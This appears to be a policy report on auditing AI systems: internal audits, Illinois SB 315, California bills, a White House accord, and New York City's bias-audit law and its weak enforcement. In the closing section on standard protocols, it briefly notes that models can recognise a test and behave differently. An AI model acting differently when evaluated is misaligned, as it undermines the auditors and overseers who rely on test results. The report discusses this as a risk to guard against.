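A company's internal auditors are usually the cheapest check, and they know where to look. The retail chain's auditors could pick 50 rejections at random, reconstruct each one from the logs and ask a recruiter who wasn't involved to decide again. But they work for the company they criticise, so they should report to the board and not to the HR director.

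Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer has missed. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October 2026 with additional safeguards. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

The AI Act's notified bodies check only certain biometric systems and AI in some regulated products, so they will not observe the retail chain's recruiters.

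### Illinois, California and the White House accord

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of the largest AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California's and New York's frontier model laws do not require independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to outside verification of companies' reports, as in the EU's Digital Services Act.

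The Illinois audit duty applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls.

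A pre-signing version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets detailed rules for the audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe the auditor's method and any material deviations from the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

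These rules on independence are strong, but the developer partly sets the criteria it is audited against. The law requires each large developer to write a safety framework that defines its own risk thresholds, and to comply with that framework. An auditor could therefore correctly find that a developer with lenient thresholds complied in full. National and international standards could tighten the criteria somewhat, because the framework has to explain how the developer incorporates them.

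Two Californian bills take other approaches. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI products, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The defence would give developers a reason to seek certification, but certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards to attract them. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol in a public state registry and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Anyone planning around either bill would need to confirm whether it became law, and in what form.

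The only comparable federal commitment is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI presents its four assessors as a way of meeting it. But nobody can enforce it in court, and a signatory that chose a friendly auditor would break no law. OpenAI wants Congress to go further, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements.

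| Check | Whom it binds | Does it cover the retail chain's use of its agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company that chooses to have one | Yes, if the chain includes the agent |
| Notified body under the AI Act | Providers of some biometric systems and regulated products | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No |
| California SB 813, early version | No one, because certification would be voluntary | No |
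| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Only if the chain hires one there |
| White House accord | The six signatories, without legal force | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Yes, for jobs in the city |

The developer of the recruitment agent's language model may have to undergo an audit in Illinois. The chain could read the published report to learn how the developer manages catastrophic risks, but the report would not cover older applicants who lose out on shop jobs.

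### What happened in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the main exception because it binds deployers. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how often it gives them high scores. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

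The audit does not cover age, so it would not detect that a recruitment agent rejects almost everyone over 55. It also does not test whether recruiters notice the tool's mistakes. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data.

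Few employers appear to have published anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do so. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has no such tool or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.

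New York City did little to check whether companies complied with Local Law 144. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The department looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they do not know exists, so enforcing a law against hidden discrimination requires inspections that do not depend on complaints.

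Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

The Illinois law avoids some of these mistakes. Outsiders can check a company's revenue more easily than the influence of a hiring tool, and the law gives the auditor a right to documents. The first audits are more than a year away, so nobody knows yet whether the reports will contain anything a developer would rather have hidden.

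### Does certification predict better results?

No study has yet compared wrongful rejections at companies with and without certified AI oversight. The closest evidence comes from workplace safety, because companies have certified their safety management for decades and many must record injuries.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, studied US workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others. After certification, their injuries and illnesses fell by about a fifth compared with similar uncertified workplaces. A buyer who used the certificate to choose a safer supplier would therefore have been right on average.

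ISO 9001, a more general certificate that covers quality management, had less effect. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies with and without it. Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted it, but the total cost of injuries did not. An earlier review by Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007) found too little good evidence to recommend for or against safety management systems.

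These results suggest that a certificate is more informative when the standard deals directly with the harm in question. By that reasoning, a certificate for human oversight would be more useful to rejected applicants than one for general quality management. But the comparison with injuries may be too favourable. A warehouse manager and the insurer find out when a worker breaks an arm, whereas the chain usually doesn't learn that it rejected a good applicant, so it has no regular reports of mistakes to help it correct a certified procedure.

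### Standard protocols as evidence

The best argument for standard protocols is that they make results comparable, so the chain could choose between agents by their test results. OpenAI similarly argues that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. Buyers and applicants should ask for seats on it, because a test written only by the companies that have to pass it will probably be easy.

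Small companies could gain the most. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about what counts as compliance may keep these companies from using AI at all, because they have no compliance department to work it out. With a standard, they know what an authority will ask for and can share costs. If an expert needs an hour to write each of 300 realistic planted errors, the work takes 300 hours, or six hours per customer when spread over 50 customers. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite savings of 40% to 70% in compliance costs from software that automates such work, though this figure does not come from AI oversight.

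Companies can't share the time their recruiters spend on the test in the same way. A company with one recruiter could use 50 planted errors and accept a less precise result, but it could not rely on another company's detection rate.

The most serious objection to standard protocols is that compliance can become box-ticking, and the evidence supports it. The RAF's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case before the fatal crash in 2006, and few employers visibly follow New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. A standard can reduce the problem by requiring at least one test that a company can fail. The test cases must be new each time, because recruiters may pass on the answers and a language model may have seen them in training. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently, which is why OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to track this.

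Different workplaces need different limits, but they can still measure detection and false alarms in the same way. Problems arise when a company presents a result from one workplace as if it applied generally.

It is harder to deal with audit results going out of date. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, while Illinois requires an audit once a year. A certificate for an AI agent should therefore state the conditions under which it holds, for example "version 3.2, shop jobs, up to 90 cases per recruiter per day", and lapse when one of them changes. The software company would dislike this, because each new language model would suspend the certificate until the company repeated the tests. It could reduce the cost of retesting by changing the model twice a year instead of every month.
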